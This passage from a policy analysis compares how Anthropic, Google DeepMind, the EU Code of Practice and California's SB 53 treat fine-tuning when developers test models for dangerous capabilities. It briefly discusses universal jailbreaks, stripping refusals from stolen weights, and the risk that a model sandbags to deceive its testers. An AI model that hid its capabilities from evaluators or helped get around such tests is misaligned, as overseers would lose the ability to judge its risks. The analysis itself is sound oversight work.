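The longer interval is easy to defend because good fine-tuning takes time, and a team that has to start again every three months will tend to reuse old methods. But Anthropic did not require testers to use the extra time for more fine-tuning. It also wanted them to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a new assessment becoming due. That is little time to gather expert data, train copies of the model for several dangers and test them.

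Replacing the 1% rule with a realistic-attacker standard made the policy more sensible in principle, because the standard doesn't grow with the developer's own spending. It also made compliance harder to check. Anyone who knew the testing and training costs could have worked out whether testers had spent close to 1% of the training cost, but people can disagree about what a realistic attacker would do.

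### What Anthropic "will" do and what it will "consider"

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) lists four things that Anthropic must show before it can leave a model under its ordinary protections. One of them concerns elicitation, and it combines obligations of different strength:

- Anthropic has to demonstrate that researchers cannot get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers".
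- It has to assume that attackers may get around refusals with clever prompts or steal the weights, and should therefore test models without refusal training and similar safety mechanisms.
- It "will also consider the possible performance increase" from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.
- At minimum, it will perform "basic finetuning for instruction following, tool use, minimizing refusal rates".

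Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from about six weeks earlier, has the same wording. Anthropic described 2.1 as a minor update and did not list elicitation among the changes, so the passage very probably dates from version 2.0.

The firm minimum therefore covers only basic fine-tuning. Training for instruction following and fewer refusals produces roughly a helpful-only model, and training for tool use lets that model work with a scaffold. Neither teaches the model biology. In the earlier invented example, the company could have met this minimum with a model that got 49 answers right. Training on the 5,000 biology questions, which raised the score to 66, is the kind of step Anthropic would "consider".

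It isn't clear how much work "considering" involves. Testers might train a copy on biology data and measure the difference, or they might write a paragraph estimating it. The first bullet favours the stricter reading, because a written estimate hardly demonstrates what a determined attacker could not do. But the word "extrapolate" lets testers reason from smaller efforts to larger ones, and Anthropic would have had little reason to set such a low minimum if it expected task-specific fine-tuning every time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the case was good enough.

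The text is more precise about the minimum than version 1.0 and applies it to every threshold. It is weaker on task-specific fine-tuning, because the main text has no equivalent of the old autonomy appendix's instruction to train the model on similar tasks.

### Burden of proof, theft and cybersecurity

Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. That is stricter on paper than OpenAI's version 2, where low scores on automated tests can be enough to clear a model. But the rule helps less with under-elicitation than it might seem, because weak elicitation lowers scores and so makes the case for safety look stronger, which means someone still has to check how hard the testers tried.

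Anthropic dealt with theft better than OpenAI did. It planned to leave a margin in case someone pushed a model past a threshold in the months after testing, either by stealing and modifying it or by using one of Anthropic's own fine-tuning products. This avoided the weakness in OpenAI's version 2, which relied on OpenAI's own security when deciding how much security a model needed. Anthropic admitted that such future effects were very difficult to estimate. It counted only techniques available to a moderately resourced group, excluding those that required large custom infrastructure or confidential information.

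One of Anthropic's later remarks makes the low minimum easier to justify. In May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders it had to defend against at ASL-3, it explained in the changelog that the main danger at the lower weapons threshold comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats all of a model's refusals, than through theft. People who jailbreak a product can't fine-tune it, so a helpful-only model with tools is reasonably close to what they would have. As in OpenAI's case, the argument is weaker if a thief shares a fine-tuned copy.

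The elicitation rule also covered fewer dangers than before. Version 2.2 had capability thresholds for weapons and AI research, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic promised to test cyber capabilities before or after release and to document notable results. Since the four things Anthropic had to show all related to capability thresholds, it did not have to do even the basic fine-tuning for cyber tests.

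### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic called version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the policy where necessary and be more transparent and accountable about its decisions. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason, arguing that if one developer pauses for safety while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of others from more ambitious industry-wide recommendations, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

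Anthropic has dropped the elicitation requirement. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, contains no duty to fine-tune a test model and no minimum standard of elicitation, and neither does version 3.4, from July. Anthropic's list of changes since 3.0 does not mention elicitation, so the requirement was evidently removed in the February rewrite. The changelog still records that "more general requirements" replaced the 1% rule in 2024, but those requirements are no longer in the policy. METR's December 2025 comparison credits Anthropic with a commitment to basic fine-tuning, but it describes a text that Anthropic replaced about two months later.

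This change fits another reason Anthropic gave, which is that it could not yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold. Anthropic therefore built its recommendations around strong arguments for safety rather than fixed lists of controls. It acknowledged the drawback that one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. The argument about competition does not explain the change, because fine-tuning a copy for a test takes money and time but does not require a developer to hold back a model while its rivals release theirs.

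Anthropic could have kept a minimum anyway. The sentence on basic fine-tuning in version 2.2 named no particular test, so it would probably not have gone out of date quickly.

### What remains in the current text

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry still cover attackers who modify a model. For the more serious weapons threshold and the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe by getting unauthorised access to models or modifying them, explicitly including "stolen or modified model weights". A developer would struggle to make that argument well without knowing what fine-tuning does to its model. But Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own.

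The thresholds themselves no longer mention post-training. Anthropic revised the more serious weapons threshold in May 2026, and a model now reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Such a team could presumably fine-tune the model if it obtained the weights. The definition does not specify whether testers should assess the model as it is or as the team could modify it. In the first version of the policy, the 1% rule settled this question for ASL-3.

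Dropping the old rule for the less serious weapons threshold is defensible. In version 2, Anthropic needed careful elicitation mainly to show that a model didn't need stronger protections. It now plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against this kind of misuse anyway, so testing a fine-tuned model would often not change what Anthropic does. This reasoning doesn't apply to the more serious weapons threshold, where Anthropic plans to protect against a wider range of uses and still has to judge whether a model has reached it.

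### Whether elicitation moved into the Risk Reports

Version 3 introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its protections against them. Each report must cover capability evaluations and their results. Anthropic also promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. It could describe how it fine-tuned a test copy, but the report does not have to include elicitation methods, so it could also give only the scores.

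When a Risk Report describes protections, Anthropic has to keep to them or disclose noteworthy changes. The policy has no such rule for test methods, so Anthropic could fine-tune a model for one report and not for the next without disclosing the change.

Outside reviewers might notice if Anthropic tested a model without fine-tuning it. Anthropic wants them to have significant experience with dangerous capability evaluations and to know how such tests can mislead, and their job includes judging the strength of its analysis. A full external review is mandatory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, has been able to request a review in other cases. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual check on whether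 it followed the policy's main procedures, but the policy contains no elicitation procedure, so there is no fine-tuning requirement to check.

Test results also have fewer automatic consequences than they used to. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. For example, it will delay if it has a model that can automate AI research, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

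## Google DeepMind's framework texts, 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework: 1.0 in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 and 3.1 in April 2026. None of them promises to fine-tune a model for a dangerous capability test. Version 1.0 came closest, with a footnote that counted what a model could do after fine-tuning as part of its capabilities. Google DeepMind dropped the footnote in version 2.0 without giving a reason.

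### Footnote 6

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels, or CCLs. To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause harm in a field, then the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm. The framework has CCLs for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. A model reaches one of the two biosecurity levels if it can significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats.

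In footnote 6, Google DeepMind wrote that a model's capabilities include those resulting from "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding" that turns it into a functioning system. In the earlier invented example, the model got 49 questions right with tools and 66 after fine-tuning. If that fine-tuning is reasonably foreseeable, the ability to get 66 right counts as one of the model's capabilities, even if nobody ever does the fine-tuning.

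Google DeepMind did not tell its testers to fine-tune its models. It discussed their methods only under "Future work", where it said it was working to equip them with state-of-the-art elicitation techniques so that they would not underestimate the models' capabilities. Five months earlier, OpenAI had promised to test copies of its models fine-tuned for each misuse vector, and Anthropic's first policy had called for training its models on tasks similar to those in its autonomy tests before running the tests.

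*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that the company might have rushed out the framework before an AI summit in Seoul the following week. The post also reported hearsay that the safety team had better and more detailed plans. Google DeepMind called the framework exploratory and aimed to implement it by early 2025. In the announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the risks were beyond the capabilities of present-day models, which, if true, left time to improve elicitation.

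### Whether the definition implied a duty

On a strong reading, footnote 6 committed Google DeepMind to fine-tuning. The company said it would test whether its models were approaching CCLs. If a model counts as having reached a CCL once foreseeable fine-tuning would bring it to that level, testing only the unmodified model isn't enough to tell whether it has reached one. Testers would have to fine-tune a copy or find equally good evidence of what fine-tuning would do.

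On a weak reading, the footnote only explains what the company means by "capabilities". Testers have to allow for fine-tuning, but they can estimate its effect from earlier models or expert judgement and lower the alarm threshold to match. Suppose 60 right answers would be worrying and the testers expect fine-tuning to add 15. They set the threshold at 45, and the model with 49 right answers exceeds it without anyone having fine-tuned it. If they had expected fine-tuning to add only 10, they would have set the threshold at 50 and missed a model that would have given 66 right answers after fine-tuning.

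The weak reading fits the text better, since Google DeepMind promised no particular method and acknowledged that it was still working on elicitation. But the strong reading better describes the evidence the company would need, because an estimate of what fine-tuning adds is worth little unless somebody has fine-tuned a comparable model and measured the difference.

Even the strong reading doesn't specify how much fine-tuning to include. Google DeepMind set no spending limit like Anthropic's 1%. Removing refusals is plainly foreseeable, but people could disagree about whether a thief would spend millions on expert biology data. The words about a functioning system are also ambiguous. They could cover building a system for an attacker's single purpose, or only the ordinary work of turning a raw model into a usable assistant, in which case basic fine-tuning would be enough.

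### Six times the compute, or three months

Google DeepMind calls its main tests early warning evaluations. In version 1.0, a model "passed" them if it might reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL) before the next round of testing. The company would then draw up a response plan. If it didn't have suitable safeguards ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

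Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, which it estimated was roughly equivalent to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger, and "for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". It didn't define fine-tuning progress, but evidently meant its ordinary work on improving a model after the main training run, such as making it better at coding or following instructions. This work can also make a model more dangerous, so the company planned to test again after every three months of it. The phrase is about when to test, and doesn't commit testers to fine-tuning a copy of the model for the test.

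The company also wanted a buffer, so it would choose tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a CCL. Suppose a model would reach the CCL at 600 units of effective compute and starts passing the tests at 100. In the worst case, testers examine it at 99 units and it fails. It then passes the next test, at 594 units, just before reaching the CCL.

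Anthropic's first policy also had a sixfold buffer, but Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase, which left some room for delays and mistakes. Google DeepMind had almost no such room because its buffer and testing interval were the same size. The three-month tests might catch a model in between, but a model can also gain from more compute and more fine-tuning together. It might reach a CCL with five times the compute and ten weeks of fine-tuning, although neither alone would trigger a new test.

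The buffer allowed for improvements the company would make later, whereas footnote 6 was about what fine-tuning could already bring out of the current model. Testers who skipped fine-tuning and relied on the buffer instead would have needed it to cover both.

### What replaced the footnote

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has a sentence about testing instead of a definition of capabilities that includes the results of fine-tuning. Google DeepMind kept that sentence in version 3.0 and expanded it in version 3.1. The company also removed the fixed interval for testing.

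| Version | Fine-tuning and elicitation | When to test | Margin below a CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Capabilities include those from "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding" | Every 6x in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | 6x in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Testers seek to use "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations" | "Regularly", and when a model may be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones | An alert threshold of unstated size |
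| 3.0, September 2025 | Same as 2.0 | For a new model's first external deployment, and for later versions that are materially more capable | An alert threshold of unstated size |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Testers seek to use "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" | Before a new model's first external deployment, and for later versions if a gain could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable | An alert threshold "marginally earlier" than the CCL |

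The sentence in version 2.0 has one advantage over the footnote: it describes something testers do. Testers decide which augmentations are appropriate, and these could include fine-tuning, but Google DeepMind does not say so. From version 2.0 onwards, the only fine-tuning the framework mentions by name is safety fine-tuning, one of the safeguards.

The augmentations also have a narrower purpose. Google DeepMind wants to assess the systems that people "will likely" produce with the model, whereas the footnote covered any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning. Someone stealing a model and training it on pathogen data is foreseeable, but a tester could reasonably consider it unlikely. In its comparison of frameworks, METR counts this sentence as an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities, which seems generous.

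Version 2.0 still listed elicitation under future work. Google DeepMind wrote that its evaluators were getting better at estimating what different threat actors could achieve with its models, given "a growing number of possible post-training enhancements". These enhancements include fine-tuning, so the passage still covers it, but the word "estimate" fits the weak reading of the old footnote. The company removed the future work section in version 3.0.

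### The reasons the company gave

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it had removed autonomy as a separate risk domain because its new section on misaligned models covered most of the advanced risk. It also wrote that it now applied a stricter process for deployment safeguards to all CCLs because they all warranted it. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of version 2.0, covers deployment safeguards, security levels and deceptive models. Neither document explains why the footnote or the fixed interval disappeared.

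There is a reasonable case for dropping the interval. When Anthropic relaxed its own schedule in 2024, it argued that frequent deadlines led to rushed testing. A sixfold increase in effective compute may also be a poor measure of progress for a model that improved mainly through better fine-tuning. These arguments don't apply to footnote 6, which set no schedule and required no technique that might go out of date.

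Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that, for version 3.0, the company had sharpened its CCLs to identify the threats that needed the strictest governance and had described its risk assessment in more detail. They did not discuss fine-tuning in tests. The framework itself gives a reason for assessing a later version of a model when its capabilities change materially. The model may then pose a different risk, or the old justification for accepting the risk may no longer hold.

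### Testing after a change in capability

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is firmer about when to test. Version 1.0 said the company was "aiming to evaluate" its models, and version 2.0 said "we intend to evaluate" them. Version 3.0 says the company conducts a risk assessment for a new frontier model's first external deployment. The company still only "seeks" to use appropriate augmentations.

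Testing a model when its capabilities change makes more sense than testing on a fixed schedule, provided the company notices the change. Google DeepMind looks at broad evaluations of skills such as coding, reasoning and use of different languages to decide whether a later version needs a new assessment. Fine-tuning on laboratory work could make a model much better at biology while barely changing these scores. Another gap is that an unchanged released model does not trigger a new assessment, even if someone outside the company discovers a much better way to fine-tune it.

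Version 3.0 also makes explicit that if the assessment indicates a model has reached no CCL, Google DeepMind deems the severe risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. The company may still add safeguards for other reasons. But if the testers missed something that fine-tuning would have revealed, Google DeepMind would be accepting the risk based on a mistaken assessment.

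In a note on machine learning research, Google DeepMind writes that other actors may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than the company puts into assessing risk, so its evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for machine learning research because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into that area than it does. The concern still applies to biology and cyberattacks. Fine-tuning would be one way to make those evaluations conservative, but so would lowering the alert threshold, and the company does not specify how conservative they have to be.

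### Version 3.1

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added inference compute to the techniques that testers should try to use. This is the computing power a model uses while working on a task, and more of it can allow longer reasoning or repeated attempts. The new version also tied the choice of techniques to the threats and scenarios Google DeepMind has identified for each threshold. Fine-tuning would be appropriate if a scenario includes an attacker with a copy of the weights, but it might not be if all the attackers use the public product.

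Google DeepMind now checks for material changes in capability when it finishes a post-training run, and the check may include lighter versions of the early warning evaluations. This is the closest remaining equivalent to the old rule about three months of fine-tuning progress. Like that rule, it concerns changes the company makes to its own models.

A new glossary defines models, thresholds and assessments, but not capabilities, so the company did not use it to restore footnote 6. Under the glossary, versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. Read literally, that definition would include a stolen copy that the thief had fine-tuned, but the rules on additional testing cover only versions that Google itself produces.

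The glossary also describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than CCLs, which seems a smaller margin than the old sixfold buffer. If a model crosses an alert threshold but Google DeepMind judges the model is still far from the CCL, the company may change the threshold.

Version 3.1 adds another kind of safety margin for some risks. It introduces tracked capability levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but not severe. There is a TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none for cybersecurity. If testers wrongly place a model just below the weapons CCL, it may still receive safeguards because it has reached the TCL.

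In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the GovAI team welcomed the TCLs and the stronger security standard but criticised the company for not specifying when outside experts would take part or what information they would receive. The review did not discuss elicitation, and Google DeepMind's own list of changes does not mention it, though the list includes a general item about more detail on risk management.

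Version 3.1 seems to be the latest. It was listed first on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page in July 2026, and Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) was still reporting its changes as news in September. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the new model against both CCLs and TCLs and included sections on elicitation.

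### Who might have the weights

All four versions recommend protecting the weights of dangerous models because someone who obtained them could remove the safeguards. A helpful-only model is enough to test for that danger. In this explanation, Google DeepMind does not mention that the same person could also train the model to be better at a dangerous task.

Since version 2.0, Google DeepMind's framework has allowed weaker security if the company judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Unlike OpenAI's current framework, it does not call for testing a fine-tuned version of the model before such a release.

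Google DeepMind argues that the people a model would help most with biological and other mass-casualty weapons have few or moderate resources and are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of stealing it. Like OpenAI's similar threshold for novices, this argument overlooks the possibility that a more capable thief could share a fine-tuned copy.

For cyberattacks, however, Google DeepMind acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists them, but considers higher security probably unwarranted because it would slow innovation and defenders could adapt. The extra security measures in version 3.1 are aimed at insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. The company therefore accepts some risk that a state will steal the model, and a state with its own hackers could probably fine-tune it. Under footnote 6, testers would have had good reason to count the abilities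 added by that fine-tuning. Under version 3.1, whether those abilities count depends on whether Google DeepMind's scenarios include such a theft, and the framework does not list the scenarios.

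## What the EU code of practice and US state laws ask for

Neither the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI nor California's law on frontier AI explicitly requires developers to fine-tune a model for a dangerous capability test. The EU Code comes closer, because companies that sign it promise state-of-the-art elicitation, and it lists fine-tuning as one way to achieve this. California's law lets developers choose their own tests, but the largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it.

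### The elicitation standard in the EU Code

The EU AI Act sets binding duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, and the Code gives them a way to show they meet those duties. According to the European Commission, independent experts prepared the Code, and signing it is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter, which covers dangerous capabilities, applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

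Under Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories must test their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of a model deceiving its testers, for instance by sandbagging. The appendix lists possible techniques, including scaffolding, tools, more computing power during the test, prompt engineering and fine-tuning.

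The Code introduces this list with "such as", so fine-tuning is an example rather than a requirement. Under the Code's glossary, "including" would have introduced items that signatories must treat as a minimum. A signatory can therefore leave out fine-tuning if its other techniques meet the standard.

That may be difficult, because the glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, which it defines as the methods that developers of such models accept as the best. So a company can't justify skipping fine-tuning just because its competitors skip it too. If research shows that fine-tuning brings out a dangerous ability that prompting and tools don't, it is hard to call a test without fine-tuning state of the art.

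### Which attacker the testers have to match

Whichever techniques a signatory chooses, its elicitation must be at least as good as that of the people who might misuse the model in its risk scenarios. The elicitation must also match how the signatory expects people to use the model, including the tools they will connect to it.

In the earlier invented example, the model scored 49 before fine-tuning. If one of the company's scenarios involves an attacker who can fine-tune the model on biology questions, the company breaches the first requirement if it stops testing at that score. If every attacker in its scenarios uses the filtered product, 49 may be enough to meet the requirement.

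Under the Code, each signatory writes the scenarios itself, which is also the weak point of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework. But the Code lists model theft, safeguard removal and the release method among the possible sources of risk, so a signatory has to consider theft when it identifies risks, even if it plans to keep the weights private.

A developer might still conclude that its security makes model theft too unlikely to account for. The Code's minimum security goal covers insiders and outside groups without state backing, roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It does not cover government hackers, who are more likely to succeed in stealing a model and probably better able to fine-tune it.

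Fine-tuning also appears in Appendix 3.3, on testing safeguards. Signatories must test how well their safeguards withstand attacks, such as fine-tuning that removes refusals. A company could do this without finding out how much further training would improve its model's biology capabilities.

### Access for outside evaluators

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the new model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe, or they search early and still can't find anyone suitable. The first exemption relies partly on scores from lightweight benchmarks, which may not show how much more the new model would gain from fine-tuning.

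The Code calls for "adequate" access, including, where appropriate, access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Its example is a helpful-only model "if it exists", so the company does not have to make one. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That is probably enough time to test an existing helpful-only model, but not much time to collect expert data and train a new copy for several dangerous capabilities.

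The Code does not explicitly give external evaluators the right to fine-tune the model, but they could argue that they need it because their tests have to meet the same elicitation standard as the company's own. If state-of-the-art elicitation for a particular danger includes fine-tuning, access that rules it out is inadequate.

### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Safety and Security chapter, according to METR (2026). Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

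The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Code is not binding. Poor elicitation is therefore not automatically illegal, but it weakens a signatory's claim to have met its duties under the Act. Only the Commission enforces the Act's rules on these models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls start on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect.

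These powers could help the Commission find out whether a company fine-tuned a test copy. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results and strategies, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The public may learn much less, because signatories have to publish a summary of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the summary needs only a high-level description of the results.

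### California's duty to follow a published framework

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how they set capability thresholds, assess whether a model has reached them and use outside evaluators. The law sets no standard for elicitation, and it mentions fine-tuning only when explaining how to count the computing power used to develop a model.

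So a developer could apparently comply with a framework in which it promises to test only the released model. But if it promises to fine-tune a copy for each danger, it has a legal duty to do so. Breaking its own framework can cost it up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the law had already applied in early 2025, Google DeepMind might have had to justify dropping its footnote on fine-tuning, and OpenAI might have had to justify dropping its promise of fine-tuned copies. This would have depended largely on how "material" was interpreted, because the law does not define it.

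Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, which can be in a system card, summarising their risk assessments and the results. They don't have to explain how they elicited the model's capabilities, so a developer could report a biology score without mentioning whether the testers had fine-tuned the model. But the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a developer followed its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

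Only California's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Whistleblowers may matter most for fine-tuning, because outsiders can't see whether a company trained a test copy. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing safety risks if they report their employer to the Attorney General and have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law.

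### The companies' compliance documents

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU Code.

Its wording on elicitation is less detailed than the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI keeps the caveat about lower bounds but leaves out the instructions on refusals, scaffolds and fine-tuning. It promises "state-of-the-art evaluations" but does not say that they include fine-tuning.

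The document does say that OpenAI will include "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. As an example, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Such margins could make up for some missing fine-tuning, but OpenAI doesn't say how large they are.

OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, although the Code normally requires independent evaluators. OpenAI is still bound by what it accepted when it signed the Code, and the full framework may be more specific than the public summary. But OpenAI could have included a sentence on elicitation. METR (2025) included a requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation in an example framework based mainly on the Code.

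Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, becoming the first major AI company to announce such a compliance document, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers and covers cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold at the time. The announcement does not discuss elicitation.

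In the announcement, Anthropic called the Responsible Scaling Policy its "voluntary safety policy" and said it would use the new framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. It also argued that the law ensures developers' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". This protection is weaker for promises that a company makes only in a voluntary policy. When Anthropic removed the requirement for at least basic fine-tuning from the Responsible Scaling Policy two months later, SB 53 presumably did not require it to give a reason.

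The same division affects OpenAI's one explicit reference to fine-tuning before a release of weights, because that reference is in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI released a model's weights without fine-tuning a test copy, it would probably not be breaking its official framework under SB 53. The Attorney General could argue otherwise, since the law defines a framework broadly and OpenAI writes that its two documents "together describe" its practices. The ban on misleading statements about risk management could apply to either document.

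Google also signed the Code, which sets a higher standard than Google's own Frontier Safety Framework. The Code requires Google's testers to reach the state of the art, not just "seek" to use appropriate techniques.

### Whether SB 53 discourages precise promises

A law that makes developers keep their promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer's framework says it will fine-tune one copy of its model for each of three dangers, using at least 5,000 expert examples per copy. If the data for one copy arrives late and the developer trains it on only 4,000 examples, it has broken its framework, even though the test may still be very good. A rival that promised only "appropriate" elicitation and did no fine-tuning would be much harder to sue.

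The $1 million fine alone should be a minor concern, since it is 0.2 percent of the lowest revenue at which these duties apply. A public lawsuit over safety promises could do far more damage, especially to a company that has built its reputation on safety.

OpenAI's compliance document fits this argument, because it contains less detail on elicitation than the voluntary framework. But the document is a summary, which may also explain the missing detail. The argument explains the earlier changes less well, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both weakened their wording on fine-tuning months before California enacted SB 53 in September 2025.

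The law also makes vague promises easier to notice. Every large developer has to publish a framework, so critics can compare the frameworks and ask why one company promises fine-tuning and another does not. A company that replaces a precise promise with a vague one has to justify the change publicly if it is material. Precise promises also become more valuable, because a company can face a penalty for breaking one or for falsely claiming to have kept it.

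This only works if someone notices and then puts pressure on the company. California does not penalise a company for being vague about elicitation in its framework, and a company that was vague from the start has no change to justify. The EU code partly avoids this problem by setting its own standard. A signatory can't lower that standard by writing less in its framework, although it can dispute what the state of the art requires.

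Two more state laws, New York's RAISE Act and one in Illinois, take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53, but METR considers it otherwise quite similar and does not mention a rule on elicitation. The Illinois law will require yearly independent audits from 2028, which will check whether developers followed their frameworks but not whether their models are safe. An auditor could ask for the training records of a fine-tuned copy that a developer had promised to make, but would have little to check if the developer had promised only "appropriate" methods.

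## What the developers' test reports say was fine-tuned

Between August 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI published system cards for GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, deep research, and o3 with o4-mini. Only one set of biology or cybersecurity scores in these five cards is labeled "fine-tuned", and it is for a copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI ran on three laboratory tasks. OpenAI tested the newer models as shipped, without refusals, or with tools, and reported no biology or cybersecurity scores for copies trained to be good at a dangerous task.

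In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also began treating some models as past a capability threshold without proof that they had crossed it. A developer that does this no longer needs to test a fine-tuned version to decide how to treat the model, though it may still need such a test to show that the model is below the next threshold.

### Versions tested

The table shows which versions OpenAI reported on in its biology and cybersecurity tests.

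| System card | Shipped | Helpful-only | Tools or scaffold | Task-specific fine-tuned | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Yes | Yes, in a biology trial | Yes | No scores | Which tests used "custom training" |
| o1, December 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly, but only for GPT-4o | What OpenAI trained the GPT-4o copy on, and whether it trained o1 for any test beyond removing refusals |
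| o3-mini, January 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly, with the same GPT-4o scores | The same two things, for GPT-4o and o3-mini |
| Deep research, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No scores | Whether "custom post-training" went beyond removing refusals |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No scores | Whether "custom post-training" went beyond removing refusals |

The first four cards came out under OpenAI's beta framework, in which OpenAI promised to test copies fine-tuned for each misuse vector but did not promise to publish the results. The fifth was the first card under version 2 of the framework, whose default is to test a model that almost never refuses. The model versions in the table hardly changed when the framework did, so version 2 may have described what OpenAI was already doing. Steven Adler's 2025 criticism draws on the same cards.

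OpenAI trained a research-only copy of GPT-4o to answer risky biology questions without refusing. It then randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT-4o or that copy. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* shows the pass rates only in a chart and rates the biological risk as low. A commentary on the card, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, pointed out that the chart shows a clear benefit to users that OpenAI did not mention in the text.

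In the next three cards, OpenAI called its research versions "pre-mitigation" models. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes them as models with different post-training that lack the launched models' additional safety training. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI (2025) added that it actively trained them to be helpful even when the answer would be unsafe, so the "pre-mitigation" models were helpful-only models.

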